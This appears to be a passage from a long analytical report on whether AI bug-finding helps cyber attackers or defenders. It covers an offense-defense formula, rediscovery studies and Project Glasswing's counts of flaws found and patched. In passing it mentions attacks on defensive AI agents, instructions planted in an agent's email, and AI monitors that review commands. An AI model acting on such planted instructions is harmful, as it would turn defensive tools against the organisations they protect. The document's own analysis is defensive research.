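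Another part of the home advantage is that software makers can read their own source code, while outsiders often have only the finished program. Schneier thinks this advantage won't last, because he expects AI tools to become good enough to find flaws in a shipped product without the source. Open-source code is already visible to everyone. The British government encourages its departments to publish new source code, and the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot that used AI to scan those repositories for flaws. Attackers could run the same scan, but only the government could change the code. A company that buys its software may have neither the source code nor the right to repair it.

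The NCSC itself doubts that defenders can use their advantages quickly. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker mainly needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, while a defender who wants to block a strange connection must first be sure that no customer depends on it. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up.

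He proposes ranking defensive actions by how much they could harm the business and automating the safest first. These are often tasks where the AI only advises a person. He also wants research on how to prove that an action is safe. For example, AI could analyse traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. If that research succeeds, AI would ease the political problem too, since a manager could approve an automatic block without risking an outage. Until then, an organisation may have plenty of cheap AI labour but be afraid to let it act.

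### Mozilla's claim that defenders can win

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, went further in April 2026. After an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* said, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Browser makers had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit, so they tried to make exploits so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Their automated tests relied largely on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing missed flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. An attacker could therefore spend months of expert time looking for a single flaw, while Mozilla didn't have enough experts to look for all of them. If a machine can find whatever an expert can, that advantage disappears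 and every flaw becomes easy to find. Mozilla argues that because Firefox has a finite number of defects, defenders can eventually find them all.

Mozilla says it has not found any kind of flaw that people can find but the model can't, or any flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Its team has long experience with expert bug reports, so its view is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't settle whether a later model will find flaws that today's experts would miss. Mozilla thinks it won't, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they can reason about. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand, since bugs might then get harder to find as quickly as the tools get better at finding them.

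In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla, but only if defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox has a full-time security team, but the maker of an old internet-connected camera may not have one.

Even complete success at fixing software flaws would stop only the attacks that use them. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, expects that once attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the contest will move to areas that machines don't yet handle well, such as insider threats. Shlegeris's proposals would then matter more, because they deal with people who already have a valid account. Attackers would also target the defensive AIs, and Schneier's essay on instant software lists such attacks among the big unknowns.

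### Early deployments

The UK government has put the labour argument into practice on its own software. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly in-person sessions at which teams used leading models, built their own tools around them, and kept the approaches that worked. Two government pilots have helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The fixes matter because finding flaws alone would only have produced a longer list of problems. But the count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain, and Shlegeris left this use of AI to find flaws out of his essay.

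Two other projects come closer to his mechanisms. A February 2026 post on LessWrong presents aegish, which uses language models to block malicious shell commands before they run, much as in his first proposal. For investigating alerts, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks claims that 15 people working with AI agents run a security operations centre that covers 23,000 users, eight data centres and 85,000 customers, as Defence Connect's *Cyber loyal wingmen* reports. If the figure is right, AI may be saving a great deal of labour there. However, the headcount doesn't measure how many intrusions the agents miss, and the company has a commercial interest in the claim.

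Futurescot reports that Britain also plans a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield, which the NCSC is developing with the government's technology department. ASD says that any advantage for defenders depends on whether they adopt AI tools at least as quickly as attackers and have enough capacity to check and fix what the tools find. A good way to test Shlegeris's ideas would be to hire people to attempt a theft from inside a company, with AI review on for some attempts and off for others, and compare how far they got. The trial would also need to measure how much legitimate work the AI delayed, because staff who lose an hour a day to false alarms will soon ask for their old permissions back.

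## The view that attackers gain first and defenders later

AI may help attackers first and defenders later, so the fear that it mainly helps attackers and Mozilla's hope of finding every flaw in Firefox could both be justified, at different stages. Suppose attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws with steadily improving tools. At first each side finds a few flaws, mostly different ones, so attackers can use those the defenders have missed. If the tools keep improving, defenders eventually find nearly everything, and attackers run out of flaws that only they know about. Guo and colleagues think AI could follow roughly this course if defenders coordinate. Garfinkel and Dafoe had already put the argument into a formula in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), where they call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

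### The formula

Let $N$ be the number of flaws in the defenders' software, $A$ the effort that attackers put into searching for them over some period, and $D$ the defenders' effort. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, so a better tool counts as more effort even if nobody works longer hours. The attackers gain a zero-day whenever they find a flaw that the defenders have missed. If the two searches are independent, the defenders have a chance of $D/N$ of having found any given flaw on the attackers' list, and the expected number of zero-days is

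$$E = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The minimums are there because nobody can find more than $N$ flaws.

If attackers and defenders each put 10 units of effort into a program with 100 flaws, the attackers find 10 flaws and the defenders also find one of those, which leaves 9 zero-days. At 50 units each, the attackers find 50 flaws and the defenders know half of them, which leaves 25. At 90 units each, 9 remain, and at 100 there are none.

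Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute the rise to what they call gap exploitation. When both sides search only a little, they find different flaws by chance, so most of the flaws the attackers find are ones the defenders missed. The fall comes from defensive saturation, when the defenders have covered so much that few gaps remain. A border wall works in much the same way. An invader can go around a wall that covers half the border, so building the second half adds much more protection than building the first.

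The number of zero-days attackers have peaks and then falls even when the two sides put in unequal effort. Attackers who put in twice as much effort as the defenders have 50 zero-days at the peak, and attackers who put in half as much have 12.5. In both cases, the peak comes when the defenders have found half of the flaws.

Defenders are still far from safe after the peak, because an attacker may need only one way in. Attackers need $N/(N-D)$ units of effort to expect one zero-day, where $N$ is the total number of flaws and $D$ is the number defenders have found. With 100 flaws, that is about 1.1 units when defenders have found 10, 2 units at 50, 10 units at 90 and 100 units at 99. The first 90 discoveries multiply the effort attackers need by ten, and the next nine multiply it by ten again. If both sides put in equal effort, the expected number of zero-days drops below one only when each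 has found about 99 flaws.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, points out that this result depends on companies investing in defence. If they don't, $D = 0$ and the formula gives $E = A$ until the attackers have found every flaw, so each flaw they find is a zero-day and better tools help only the attackers.

The formula also rests on three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the period, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic mechanism still holds when discoveries are correlated or returns diminish. But correlation changes the numbers a great deal, and new flaws can prevent the shift from attackers gaining to defenders gaining.

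### Whether both sides find the same flaws

If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders gain, because a flaw that both know about isn't a zero-day. For a program with 100 flaws, the table compares independent searches with two extremes. In one, both sides find flaws in the same order. In the other, attackers look only where defenders haven't. The figures for the extremes were calculated from Garfinkel and Dafoe's definitions and are not results from their paper.

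| Effort on each side | Same flaws | Independent searches | Attackers avoid the defenders' finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Overlap matters most at moderate levels of effort, where the same effort can produce anything from no zero-days to 50. It matters less if one side searches harder. If attackers put in 50 units of effort and defenders put in 40, attackers still have 10 zero-days with complete overlap, compared with 30 if the two sides search independently.

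The debate over how much attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlap began well before AI could find flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether defenders were finding the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database, worked out when each had entered the software, and looked for signs that discoveries slowed as programs aged. For four operating systems he found no clear slowdown. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. Even an analysis that he knew exaggerated the decline implied that finding half of a set of flaws would take about two and a half years. He argued that if the supply of undiscovered flaws was hardly shrinking, an attacker was very unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw.

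Publishing a flaw could then do more harm than good, since it tells attackers about something they would probably have missed while many machines still lack the patch. Rescorla compares the cost $C_{priv}$ of attacks by the few people who know about a flaw before it becomes public with the cost $C_{pub}$ of attacks afterwards. If $p$ is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

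$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, $p$ has to exceed 91 per cent. Faster patching would lower $C_{pub}$ and make disclosure more worthwhile.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula is consistent with Rescorla's conclusion when effort is small compared with the number of flaws. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 50, the attackers have 49.75 zero-days on average, only a quarter of one fewer than if the defenders had found nothing. If both sides double their efforts, the attackers have 99. But Rescorla's data came from a period when people did most of the searching. Tools that let attackers search much more of the code would raise their chance of finding a given flaw, which is $A/N$ in the formula.

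Andy Ozment replied the same year in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with evidence that people do rediscover flaws. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. At least two finders had independently reported 14 of these flaws (7.7 per cent). This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft could credit a second finder only while it was still working on the patch, and it may not have named everyone. Ozment lists the use of similar tools among the likely causes of rediscovery.

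Ozment's finders were all on the defenders' side. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of a collection of zero-day exploits from the think tank RAND, came closer to measuring the quantity in the formula. According to The Intercept (2017), other people found and disclosed about 6 per cent of the flaws in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the collection's full 14 years. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the count left out flaws that other governments or criminals had found and kept secret. That is a serious gap for deciding whether a government should hoard exploits. It matters less here, because the formula uses the chance that defenders find a flaw that an attacker holds, and public disclosure is a fair measure of that.

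A study from Harvard's Belfer Center reports a higher rediscovery rate, with 15 to 20 per cent of flaws found independently at least twice within a year. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* notes that the Harvard and RAND studies address slightly different questions. If we take either figure as a rough value for $D/N$ over a year, defenders were well short of the halfway point at which the formula turns in their favour. This reading is loose because attackers may prefer to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find.

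### Whether AI tools overlap more than people do

AI could greatly increase the overlap between the bugs attackers find and the bugs defenders find, because both may run the same model over the same code. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' findings with 2,457 bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. Among bugs of the same type, separate runs of the model GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. So a defender who runs the attacker's model has a good chance of finding the same bugs, while a defender who relies on human bug reports may fix a largely different set. If attackers adopt AI search before defenders do, the overlap could instead shrink, which would help the attackers.

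Different AI models also seem to miss many of the same flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. Four models each found about three-quarters of the flaws, and the weakest found about a third. If their misses had been independent, we would expect fewer than one flaw to escape all eight, but 23 did. Some flaws are probably hard for every current model to find, and whichever side first gets a model that can detect them will find them first.

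The overlap is far from complete, however. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can rediscover known flaws when given the right files, four scans found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per AI model than one scan. Spreading the scans over several AI models found even more, because the models don't all miss the same flaws. An attacker who scans more often, or with a different AI model, can therefore expect to find flaws the defender missed.

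*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security scanners, suggests that the overlap between what attackers and defenders find depends on the kind of finding. Of the flaws AI models found that Snyk's own scanner also reports, 85 per cent turned up in all five identical scans, compared with 14 per cent of the models' additional reports. Many of the additional reports may be false alarms, but one side could easily miss real flaws among them that the other finds.

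A defender with a stronger AI model can also find flaws that attackers with weaker models would miss. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other AI models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview when pointed at the files that contained them. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Attackers limited to those models would have missed most of the flaws, even with this large hint. But six flaws is a tiny sample, and the comparison doesn't separate Mythos Preview's ability from the money and software behind the original search.

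Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because they foresaw that automated tools might make discoveries more correlated. The formula alone predicts an early gain for attackers, but greater overlap between discoveries could offset it.

### When the number of flaws grows

The assumption that no new flaws appear is harder to defend, because companies keep writing software and AI helps them write more of it. Start again with 100 flaws and 50 units of effort on each side, which gives 25 zero-days. If better AI doubles both efforts to 100 and the number of flaws stays at 100, the defenders find everything and zero-days end. But if the number of flaws also doubles, to 200, each side finds half of them and the formula gives

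$$E = 100 \times \frac{200 - 100}{200} = 50$$

zero-days, twice as many as before. This is a calculation from the formula, not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own result. If flaws always grow as fast as effort, defenders never get past the halfway point and the turn never comes. In this example, doubling both efforts reduces zero-days only if the number of flaws rises by less than a third.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favour defence if defenders found a large majority of the flaws in their systems, "outpacing the rate at which new vulnerabilities are introduced".

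Later work also models the arrival of new flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as arriving in a queue and leaving it when someone deals with them. When AI quadruples the arrival, attack and defence rates, the long-run number of open flaws stays the same, although each one comes and goes faster. When only the defence rate fails to rise, the number of open flaws grows substantially. So with a steady supply of new flaws, equal progress may favour neither side, and the outcome depends on which side speeds up more.

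The formula also counts a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but many machines keep running without the fix. Suppose defenders remove only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. With 100 flaws and 100 units of effort on each side, attackers can then use 50 flaws instead of none. The number of usable flaws keeps rising as each side's effort grows to 100 units, instead of starting to fall partway. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a 2026 paper that simulates a company with limited capacity for repairs, similarly finds that faster discovery alone isn't enough to protect the company.

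### Chauvin's forecast

Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, applies the same reasoning to the AI systems of 2026. He had earlier worked with the research group Epoch AI on the public evidence about Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Until recently, he writes, both sides sampled software sparsely because there was so much code and finding flaws took so much skilled labour. They rarely found the same flaws, which favoured attackers. Fuzzing changed this little because it also takes a lot of work to set up for each program. AI is easier to apply widely, and Chauvin thinks it is moving the search from sparse to dense for the first time. He expects defenders to benefit more once developers use AI to search new code before they release it, which would also slow the growth of $N$.

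He estimates that Mythos Preview, combined with any earlier methods people had used, probably found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He calls this his "best guess" and would like to hear other security specialists' estimates. If he is right, no later AI model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did. He thinks the share is this high because nobody had looked for flaws in most of the code before, and because severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone reading the right lines. He allows for exceptions, such as flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and he is least sure about weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols.

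Whether further progress helps attackers or defenders depends on how accurate this guess is. If defenders have found 75 of 100 flaws, three out of four discoveries by an independent attacker are useless, and further progress on both sides reduces the number of zero-days. If they have found only 40, further progress still helps attackers at first. The guess covers only severe flaws in code that Mythos Preview reviewed, so a company's other software may still be in the sparse stage.

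Chauvin expects a rough 2026 and 2027 even if he is right, because many users will be slow to install patches, as with React2Shell, and AI gives attackers working exploits sooner. He notes that around 4,000 flaws were rated critical in 2025, but the US agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. He attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time, which AI could remove. This assumes that critical flaws are generally worth exploiting, but some may need conditions that real systems rarely meet. He also thinks automatic exploits can help defenders, because a working demonstration makes it much easier for a maintainer to check that a report is real.

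Chauvin is more pessimistic about live intrusions, where an attacker works step by step through a victim's network, than about zero-days. Cheap AI agents would make it worthwhile to attack people and small firms that weren't worth the effort before. He thinks AI intrusions could increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and that the problem may last long after software flaws have become scarce. He leaves possible defences for later posts, so this argument is much less complete than his case about zero-days.

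Intrusions might not follow the same curve, because Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern depends on defensive saturation, meaning that defenders can cover every route with enough effort. They doubt that this is possible in missile defence, where each interceptor has some chance of missing. If 90 per cent of interceptors hit and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, on average one missile out of 10 gets through, or 10 out of 100. The defender is worse off in the larger attack, even though both sides spent ten times as much. Phishing, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave for future work, may resemble this. A filter that stops 99 per cent of malicious emails lets through 10 out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000, and attackers can always write more. Defenders can still close a whole route at once, for example by replacing passwords with physical security keys, so attackers won't necessarily keep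 the advantage.

### What to measure

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers who attract more attackers to each open flaw. In its main version, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Together with Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, this gives a list of quantities that would show which way the contest is going:

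- the share of existing flaws that defenders have found, $D/N$, and whether it has passed one half
- how fast new flaws enter software, compared with how fast defenders find them
- how much the attackers' discoveries overlap with the defenders', which depends on who has access to which AI models
- the share of known flaws that defenders fix on real machines before anyone attacks
- how much damage comes from attacks that don't draw on a limited stock of flaws, such as phishing or instructions planted in an agent's email

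$D/N$ is the hardest of these to measure because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. Defenders can estimate it by running two independent searches and comparing the results. Suppose the first search finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The first search found 30 of the second's 50, so it probably found about 60 per cent of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 100. But two similar AI models might share 45 finds because they look for the same things. The estimated total would then fall to about 67, and the defenders would believe the first search had found 90 per cent of the flaws when it had found only 60 per cent.

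## Whether AI is using up the supply of software flaws

Defenders can leave attackers without zero-days only if they find and fix most of the flaws in their software. AI has clearly made finding flaws faster. It is much less clear that flaws are getting scarce, because the number of discoveries can rise whether few or many flaws remain.

Much of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project later expanded to about 150 more organisations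 in over 15 countries. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Some of the first flaws found were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Earlier searches had missed both flaws, so a better model can increase the number of known flaws without changing the number that exist.

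### What Anthropic and its partners counted

The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic said in its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had been released, about one for every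 14 or 15 flaws. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. That could be right, but the organisations with the most flaws to report may also have been the most likely to respond.

Outsiders can't check the partners' figures, since most of the flaws are in private code. The open-source half of the project is easier to follow. Claude produces a candidate, meaning any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, decides whether the bug is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the findings without this check, and Anthropic sends them directly.

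In May there were 23,019 candidate flaws, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, nearly all at the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic applied the rate of confirmed high or critical flaws to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source code. The projection is reasonable if the checked findings resembled the unchecked ones. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 severe flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

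### Two records of the same project

Anthropic publishes its open-source results in a dashboard of running totals and a ledger of individual findings. The ledger at first lists each finding only as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the finding's text. Once the details are published, anyone can check them against the hash, so Anthropic can't change a finding unnoticed after listing it.

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 202 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, against 421 on the dashboard (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The gap has since widened. The table combines his counts with figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from an earlier VulnCheck count in June, and from Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November (2026).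 The May figure for patches comes from a mailing-list message that quotes the dashboard as it stood at the time (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

| | May–June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| All ledger entries | | 2,736 | 7,349 |
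| Ledger entries marked duplicate | | 2 | 1,670 |
| Ledger entries withdrawn | | 245 | 419 |

The November records agree fairly well, except on fixes. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger has about 5,260 findings, and the dashboard shows 5,087 reported to maintainers. The rest are presumably waiting to be reported.

The counts of fixes are harder to reconcile. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Timing may explain part of this, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. The ledger's figure is probably too low in any case, because VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic. A catalogue entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, but there usually is one. Even so, the lower number has been cited more widely. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet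 Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the project's result as 217 fixed vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck also compares those 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's list, which makes the record look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. By November, they had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings they had received, or 12 per cent, up from 97 of 1,596, or 6 per cent, in May.

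VulnCheck takes the duplicates as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held them without acting. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and puts issues that were already known in other categories. By that definition, 23 per cent of the ledger's entries repeated bugs Claude had already found. The 37,966 candidates very likely include repeats too, since Anthropic counts them before any triage.

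The ledger doesn't give enough detail to explain these repeats. They could mean that the supply is running low, because a search that has already found most of the flaws keeps finding the same ones. They could equally come from one bug that causes two different crashes, which the software logs separately.

There is some evidence that people outside Anthropic found some of the same flaws first. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived. That is few compared with the 202 findings fixed by then, and about what one would expect from older studies of rediscovery.

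### How many findings are real and serious

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 per cent. For a maintainer, this rate overstates the results, because a flaw doesn't have to be new or serious to be confirmed. Anthropic includes duplicates in the figure, as well as bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach.

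Severity is more disputed. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The outside firms agree with Claude much more closely. In Anthropic's comparison of 1,868 findings, Claude and the firms gave the same rating 88 per cent of the time. Claude rated 77 per cent of those findings high or critical, and the firms rated 76 per cent that way.

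Selection probably accounts for some of the agreement. The firms and Anthropic report the severe findings first, and the comparison includes only findings that reached the ledger. In May, the reviewers upheld Claude's high or critical rating for 69 per cent of the findings they had confirmed as real. In the November comparison, they upheld it for 96 per cent. Claude may have got better at rating flaws, but such a big jump suggests that many of the downgraded findings never entered the ledger. Anthropic says the maintainers' ratings are lower because projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Maintainers also know best which parts of their program strangers can reach, so their ratings are the better guide to how much danger a fix removes.

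The sharpest doubts come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Garrity summarises what its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote about a Mythos scan that reported five vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability.

Five reports are too few to say much, but a larger batch is now available. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings directly to open-source projects that sign up. According to VulnCheck, curl has published 34 of the reports it received. Its developers had judged 25 of them, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and deciding that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities.

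Anthropic's own check of such findings had far better results. Anthropic examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects, and The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure and only one was a false alarm. Part of the difference must be that Anthropic was assessing its own model's findings, while curl's developers assessed the ones in curl.

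But curl could also have few flaws left that AI can find. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of the real flaws in any program and adds 10 false alarms. In a program with 100 flaws, 90 of its 100 reports are right. In a program with only five flaws, the same scanner makes 14 or 15 reports, and fewer than a third are right. Curl's poor hit rate, with only minor flaws among the hits, could therefore mean that its developers had already removed most of what AI can see. It could also mean that Claude misunderstands what counts as a security problem in curl, and other evidence is needed to tell which explanation is correct.

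Across all the projects there is no such decline. The share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm has risen since May, from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent. But the number of projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws also rose, from 281 to 680, so the search keeps moving to code that it may not have covered before.

### Firefox before and after Mythos

Firefox is a better test, because two models of different strength searched it within a few months of each other. The first, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

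Opus 4.6's search missed most of the flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview then found the 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Opus 4.6 had found less than 8 per cent of the two searches' combined total, so a good result from one model is a poor guide to what the next will find.

The twelvefold rise doesn't isolate the model's effect. Mozilla may have searched much more of the browser the second time, or used much more computing. Some of the 271 flaws may also have entered with new code between the two searches. We also can't predict the result of the third search from the rise between the first two. Mozilla did fix the flaws it found, so Firefox has 271 fewer.

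Chauvin guessed that Mythos Preview found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. His guess covered only severe flaws, but if the same share held for all flaws, the 271 found would leave roughly 70 to 115 in Firefox 150. That third search could test this prediction. If a stronger model searched the same release and found 50 more flaws, the result would fit the guess. If it found 400 more, the guess would be badly wrong, and Mozilla's hope of finding every flaw would look much more distant.

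### Why fixing lags behind

However many flaws exist, finding one doesn't reduce the number until someone changes the code. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's reports to maintainers rose by about 3,500 (roughly 150 a week) and patches rose by 532 (roughly 23 a week). The backlog of reported but unpatched findings grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports today.

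The real wait should be shorter than this, because some of the reports are wrong and need no patch, and because Anthropic misses fixes that maintainers don't announce. But the direction is clear enough, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it. In its May update, Anthropic said that several maintainers had very little time to spare and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

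Much of the work is triage. Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. OSS Scanner extends this practice. Reporting directly gets real flaws to the people who can fix them much sooner, but a volunteer then has to do the checking that a paid security firm would otherwise have done. The curl developers had to read 19 reports that turned out not to describe vulnerabilities, along with six that described minor ones.

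Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product Claude Security used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in the whole project by then. Opus 4.7 is the weaker model, so the difference can't come from better searching. Anthropic attributes it mostly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. Firefox is more like the companies because it has a full-time security team.

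Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" because so few of the flaws had patches. A more ordinary explanation, which the later figures support, is that maintainers are overworked. His other complaint, that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust, is somewhat weaker now that the ledger has more entries, but it still applies to the partners' 129,000.

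Anthropic has tried to ease the load on maintainers. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August the company committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic includes a suggested patch when it has one and agrees on a pace with projects before sending them large batches of reports. But the same policy will also add pressure. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if they are severe and 45 days if they aren't, down from 90. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another two weeks. The shorter deadline may lead a company to prioritize a flaw, but it doesn't give a volunteer with 40 reports waiting any more time to work on them.

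Another approach is to reduce the amount of code attackers can reach, instead of fixing flaws one at a time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 large open-source projects. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, contained 4,500 lines of experimental code that anyone could reach before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. A new version put about 20 per cent of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. This shrinks what Manadhata and colleagues call the attack surface without changing the quality of the code, and it protects users from flaws in that code without anyone having to find them. Anthropic now argues that hunting for individual flaws scales poorly and can never guarantee security, which is hard to reconcile with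 Mozilla's view that defenders can find them all.

### Why the same count supports hope and alarm

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier writes that the flaws Mozilla fixed are gone for good, and he expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run. But he expects more danger in the near future, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one. He also points out that Britain's AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI also has a programme for defenders, Daybreak, which gives them a specialised version called GPT-5.5-Cyber (The Hacker News, 2026). If attackers can use similar models, they may well find the unfixed flaws on Anthropic's list themselves.

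We can't tell from the count alone which stage we are in. Suppose a scan finds 270 flaws in a program. The program may have had 300, leaving 30, or 3,000, leaving 2,730. If the developers fix all 270 and run a second scan that finds the same share of the flaws present, it should find about 27 in the first case and about 246 in the second.

That is why repeat scans are worth more than totals. They need some care, because a model that scans its own leftovers will keep missing whatever it can't see. It helps to run both the original model and a stronger one on the repaired code, with the same amount of computing:

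| Original model finds | Stronger model finds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Few flaws | Few flaws | Little remains that current AI can find |
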